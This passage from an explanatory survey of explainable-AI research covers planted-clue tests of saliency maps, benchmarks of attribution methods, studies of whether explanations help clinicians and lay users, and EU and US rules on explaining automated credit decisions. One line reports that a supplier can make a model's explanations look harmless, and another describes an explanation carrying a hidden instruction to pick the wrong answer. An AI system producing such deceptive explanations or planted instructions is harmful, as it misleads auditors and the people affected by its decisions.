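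The altered text is still unnatural after the correction, and the model may be responding partly to that. A ranking that beats random deletion under the same conditions has predicted the effect of that kind of deletion. If a ranking does no better than random deletion, the analyst has little reason to trust the order of its features.

### Planting a known cause

None of these tests has a correct answer to compare explanations with. Researchers can create one by training a model on data that contain an artificial clue. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs.

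To check whether a network relied on a clue, researchers added the clue to images that the network had put in other classes. They counted the network as relying on it if more than 85% of those images switched to the class associated with the clue. They also trained normal networks, for which fewer than 10% of the images switched.

They then compared each heat map of a tagged image with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. On the similarity index they used, 0.5 to 0.7 means moderate similarity and above 0.75 means high.

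| Task and network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands, ignores the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dogs, relies on the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, ignores the tag | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag whether or not the network relied on it. For dogs, the plain gradient matched the ideal map slightly better when the network didn't use the tag than when it did. A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to edit the image and run the network again, not proof that the network relies on the tag. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

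#### Clues that nobody suspects

An engineer who doesn't suspect that a network relies on a tag may check only images without one. Adebayo and colleagues simulated this by comparing the maps that normal and tag-reliant networks produced for untagged images. For images of hands, the similarity was 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation. The maps from those three methods did differ, but the engineer has only one network and so couldn't make this comparison. The difference also wouldn't reveal the tag, because it isn't in the images.

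The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For networks that relied on a planted clue, the median answer was 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad, whether or not the researchers had warned people about such clues. SmoothGrad made people less confident but didn't lead them to reject the network. The only group to reject it, with a median of 2, had received the warning and used TCAV, which tests whether a concept chosen by the user affects the network's prediction of a class.

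*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argued that some explanations may be able to detect unsuspected clues after all, and proposed a way to compare how well all types of explanation do this.

Combining many heat maps also seems to help. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) describes an experiment with photographs of horses and zebras, in which the researchers added a watermark to a growing share of the training images. They divided the pictures into segments, including the watermark, and averaged each segment's rank in LRP's heat maps. When 25% of the images had the watermark, its average rank was already about 2.3, although it changed the network's accuracy by only 3.6%. At the highest shares, its rank was 1.5, and the network classified every image with a watermark as a zebra and every other image as a horse. The averaged maps showed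 the network's reliance on the watermark much earlier than accuracy did. But the test images all had the watermark, and the researchers had given it a segment of its own, so this is an easier problem than finding a clue nobody has thought of.

#### What counts as the correct answer

Researchers can also use planted causes to check whether the other tests work. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) placed six kinds of geometric shape on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The backgrounds gave no clue to the shape, and the networks were about 99% accurate, so the correct map should highlight the shape. The researchers scored the maps from 10 explanation methods against this answer and checked which of the other tests agreed with those scores.

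Average Drop, a popular test that keeps the highlighted parts of an image and measures the model's loss of confidence, agreed least, because a map that highlights everything keeps the whole image and gets a perfect result. ROAD did better, and in a separate trial on ordinary photographs it correctly gave meaningless maps low scores. That doesn't contradict Song and colleagues, because a test can give meaningless maps low scores and still score blurry maps above sharp ones.

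Testing an explanation against an answer planted in the data assumes that the network uses the whole planted feature. A network might recognise a triangle from one corner, and a map that faithfully highlighted that corner would then score lower for leaving out the rest. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) avoid this assumption by measuring the network itself. They build artificial images, tables and time series from parts that they can remove cleanly, and define each part's true importance as how much the network's output falls when they remove it. They found significant limitations in the nine methods they tested.

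But this definition is the same as the one occlusion uses, so it would count the refused applicant's Shapley values as partly wrong, although they only treat the interaction differently. A benchmark's definition of importance has to match the question the explanation is meant to answer.

*AGOP-IxG* (2026) also reports that no method was best at finding planted causes across all the conditions of its benchmark for tabular data. It recommends that software show users how faithful each method has proved instead of choosing one by convention. A bank could follow this advice by training a copy of its model on data with a planted rule, such as a penalty for one postcode, and checking which methods find it. The test should also include missing information, since Xie and Al-Moubayed found that attributions detected added sentiment far better than deleted sentiment. A method that misses the planted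 rule is a poor choice for finding similar rules in the real model, but even a method that finds it may miss others.

Research cited by Sarpong and Commey confirms that a supplier can make a model's explanations look harmless, so passing tests does not prove that a supplied explanation is honest.

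## Whether explanations help the people who receive them

An explanation can match the model exactly and still be useless to the person who reads it, depending on what they need it for. Developers want explanations that reveal faults in a model. A doctor or loan officer needs to know when to follow the model's advice. A refused applicant may want to know how to get a different decision next time, or how to show that this one was wrong.

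### How much an explanation could help

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) judge an explanation by how much it improves decisions on a particular task. They point out that software calculates an explanation from the features of a case and the model's prediction, so it adds no information to them. Someone who could see both and used them perfectly would gain nothing from the explanation, so it can only help people who overlook or misuse information they already have.

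They first work out how much an ideal decision-maker would gain from seeing the features:

potential value = best possible performance with the features − best possible performance without them

They then measure how much of this value people already capture without an explanation, and finally how much people improve when they get one. Suppose 60% of a bank's applicants would repay, so a loan officer who approved everyone would be right 60% of the time. If perfect use of the application form would raise this to 80%, the potential value is 20 percentage points. But if officers who see only the form are already right 78% of the time, no explanation can add more than 2 points.

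Guo and colleagues used this approach to re-analyse two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Their unaided judgements captured only about a fifth of the potential value. LIME heat maps raised accuracy by 10 points and examples of similar reviews raised it by 8. But highlighting random words raised it by 7, so most of the heat maps' benefit may not have depended on which words LIME chose.

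In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. Four kinds of explanation changed their accuracy by −2 to +1 points. The explanations contained little useful information that people had not already used, and Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted this disappointing result. Their estimates of potential value are approximate for text and images because they must group similar inputs together.

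### Developers and auditors

Explanations can also fail to help the people who build models, as Adebayo and colleagues found when they showed people SmoothGrad maps from faulty dog classifiers.

Guo and colleagues tested a similar task with language data. They trained one network on data that included toxic comments and another on data without them. A language model, Qwen3-14B, stood in for a human judge. It had to decide whether a network had been trained on toxic comments, using an input and the most important features from a sparse autoencoder. The top three features contained nearly all the information an ideal judge could have used, yet showing them raised the actual judge's accuracy by only 2 points. Showing five raised it by 4. An explanation can therefore contain the right information without the reader using it, though the result may not apply to human developers because the judge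 was a language model.

Developers can follow up an explanation with an experiment, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did when they pasted a source tag onto a photograph of a car. A doctor deciding how to treat a patient usually has less time and no way to query the model again.

### Doctors given a biased model

Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. According to The Hospitalist, they recruited hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states and randomly assigned them to see AI predictions with explanations (226 people) or without (231 people). Each clinician read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the patients had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

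Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), a summary of the study, reports that clinicians who saw a standard model's predictions with explanations were 4.4 percentage points more accurate than clinicians without AI help. Because they had both the predictions and the explanations, the gain cannot be attributed to the explanations alone. Predictions from deliberately biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent the drop.

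University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how the explanations of biased models highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. These explanations clearly revealed the fault and gave clinicians good reason to ignore the models' pneumonia predictions, but clinicians did not recover their lost accuracy.

Other medical studies suggest that the prediction often matters more than the explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Working alone, they were right 82.5% of the time, compared with 87.7% when they had an AI prediction and 88.5% when they also had a SmoothGrad heat map. The increase from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. In another study, 97 clinicians gave Grad-CAM high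 ratings for trust and ease of understanding, but these ratings don't measure whether it would improve their diagnoses.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a more favourable result, but the study used only cases where the AI's advice was correct. In such a study, anything that persuades people to follow the advice will raise their accuracy. A fair test must also include wrong advice and measure whether people reject it.

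### When explanations change people's minds

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment in which people predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, participants made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then chose again. The AI was right about 11 students and wrong about four. Some participants saw only its suggestion, while others also saw which features had influenced it, shown through highlighting, a bar chart or a written description.

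The analysis covered 283 people. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% before they saw the AI's suggestion to 72.3% afterwards, but they would have been right about 73% of the time if they had accepted every suggestion. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong.

Written explanations were especially persuasive to people with no experience of AI. These participants switched to the AI's answer in 76.7% of cases where the AI was right and they were wrong, but also in 73.3% of cases where the AI was wrong and they were right. The explanations made them more willing to follow the AI without helping them tell good advice from bad. People with experience of AI did better with the same explanations, switching 51.1% of the time when the AI was right and 36.9% when it was wrong.

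Compared with no explanation, the written explanation multiplied the odds of switching by about 6.5. Because this is a ratio of odds, not probabilities, it would raise a 30% chance of switching to 74%. The estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from 2.0 to 21.7. The people who saw text or bar charts took part in a later round with a different AI system, so the format may not account for the whole difference.

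Participants often barely read the explanations, spending less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation in 44.8% of cases. In the later round, one explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% missed it. Everyone had already agreed with the AI in that case, so they had little reason to read on. Across the experiment, people spent about half as long on a suggestion when it matched their own choice. Explanations are therefore unlikely to help people catch errors they share with the model.

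### Learning from feedback

A larger body of evidence suggests that explanations work better when people find out whether the AI was right. Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 74 studies and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Explanations did not change this. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reviewed the same studies and found that only 10 of the 74 had any condition in which participants were told the correct answer after each case.

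They measured the gap between the team and the better of the two alone with Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations:

| What participants received | Results | Average gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

People can do better with an AI than alone even when the gap is negative. If a person is right 70% of the time, an AI 90% and the two together 85%, the person has improved, but the gap is negative because the pair does worse than the AI alone.

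A plausible reason for this pattern is that people who see the correct answers can learn which kinds of explanation tend to accompany mistakes. But none of the 74 studies assigned feedback at random, so the studies that gave it may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

Feedback is also hard to provide in lending. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Training on old cases with known outcomes could help, but it would leave out most of the people the bank turned away.

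### The right to an explanation in the European Union

People affected by a decision usually get no training, so the law has to settle what explanation they should receive. The leading EU ruling is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

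The Court ruled on 27 February 2025 that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people in CK's position a right to an explanation. The right covers decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, so an explanation that merely sounds convincing would not be enough.

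A company can't meet this duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of its model doesn't excuse it from explaining. The Court suggested that the Austrian court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. The Court came close to endorsing counterfactuals, but it did not make them compulsory or specify how many a company should provide.

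Companies can't refuse access simply by claiming a trade secret. They must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The ruling overrides an Austrian law that generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret.

### A ranked list or a counterfactual

American law puts more emphasis on reasons. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles refused applicants to the specific reasons for the refusal, which a lender can present as a ranked list. The bank could build this list from its feature attributions, starting with the feature that lowered the score most compared with an average applicant.

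The refused applicant's list would contain only low income, which took 1.0 off the score. Suppose a second applicant has the same income and savings but a tenure of 0.5 instead of 1:

| | First applicant | Second applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Score (2.5 needed) | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Ranked list of reasons | Low income | Low income |
| Income that would have been enough | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Savings that would have been enough | 1.0 | None |

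Two applicants refused a loan can receive the same list of features, even though the second needs a much larger rise in income and could not get the loan through savings alone. Counterfactuals show these differences, so they are more useful to someone planning another application.

A list of reasons shows how the applicant compares with others better than a counterfactual does. If the bank told the first applicant only that savings of 1.0 would have been enough, they might conclude that their savings were unusually low, when they are average. A good refusal letter could give the main reason and several counterfactuals and still be easy to read.

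### Grounds for contesting a decision

Neither kind of explanation shows whether the bank was right to refuse. Even if the applicant would have repaid the loan, it would still be true that low income reduced the score and that an income of 0.375 would have been enough, because both statements describe only the model.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes two ways in which refusing a loan can be wrong by the bank's own standards. In the first, the applicant would have repaid. In the second, the applicant's features justify a high enough chance of repayment, but the model underestimates it. The second kind of refusal is wrong even if the applicant later loses their job and would have defaulted.

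An explanation that conflicts with common sense is only weak evidence against a particular decision. For example, LIME might show that asking for a larger loan makes approval more likely. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, even if common sense is right, such a conflict shows only that the model is wrong somewhere near the applicant's case, and most models are wrong somewhere. Unlike the theorems on uninformative explanations, this argument applies even to someone who already knows exactly what the model does near that case.

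They propose three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision:

- **Incorrect data.** The applicant shows that the bank used a wrong value, and the model approves the corrected application.
- **Evidence the model ignored.** A student accused of cheating might produce early drafts of an essay, and a loan applicant might produce a signed contract for a better-paid job.
- **Disagreement between equally good models.** The bank builds many models that predict about equally well from the same data, varying design choices such as the type of model, its settings and the random seed, and some of them approve the applicant.

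The third kind is the most novel and the hardest to interpret. If 30 of 100 such models approve an applicant and 70 refuse, at least 30 must be wrong, whichever decision is correct. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore put the chance that a randomly chosen model is wrong at 30% or more. This isn't the chance that a particular refusal is wrong, because if refusal is correct, the 30 approving models are wrong and the applicant has no grounds to contest it. Disagreement between the models is a good reason for a person to review the application, but it can't by itself show which group is right.

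Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may give people a right to all these kinds of evidence. The case is strongest for evidence of incorrect data, because the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that people can see their personal data to check it. The GDPR also lets people express their point of view, which supports a right to submit new evidence. The ruling doesn't mention training extra models to see whether they agree, and lenders would probably object to the cost.

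#### The case for counterfactuals

Huang and Grote are more optimistic about counterfactuals than Freiesleben and colleagues, partly because they set a lower standard. They want enough information to show a serious possibility of error and trigger a review, whereas Freiesleben and colleagues want evidence strong enough to overturn the decision. Counterfactuals can sometimes meet the lower standard, although Huang and Grote think they are unlikely to be enough without other support. A single counterfactual also takes little computation and is easy for most people to understand.

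Explanations most clearly help people when they reveal discrimination. If a model would have selected a rejected candidate for interview had they been white, with everything else unchanged, the candidate has strong grounds to demand a review, even if an extra year of experience would also have been enough. The employer need not have treated the whole group worse on average, because the complaint is about one person's treatment.

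In other cases, people need more than a counterfactual to contest a decision. Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, was at the centre of a lawsuit over personality tests that employers used to screen job applicants. To contest a rejection, he would need to know that a better test result would have got him an interview. He would also have to show that his condition affected the result but had little bearing on his ability to do the job.

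The counterfactuals that help people contest a decision are rarely the ones that help them get a better decision next time. A discrimination complaint usually concerns things people can't change, such as race or age, while advice for a future application should concern things they can, such as savings. A company that chooses which counterfactuals to send can therefore give accurate advice about savings and leave out the counterfactual showing that race affected the decision.

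Sending every relevant counterfactual soon becomes impractical because attributes have to be checked in combination. A model might reject a Black woman and still reject her if only her race or only her gender were different, but accept her if both were. With one alternative for each of five protected attributes, there are 31 combinations to check. This is another reason to let people test their own counterfactuals, as Huang and Grote propose, with case workers who know the law and the model helping them choose. The number of tests has to be limited because someone with enough answers could copy the model or infer private information from it. Case workers would also make this much more expensive than sending an automatic counterfactual.
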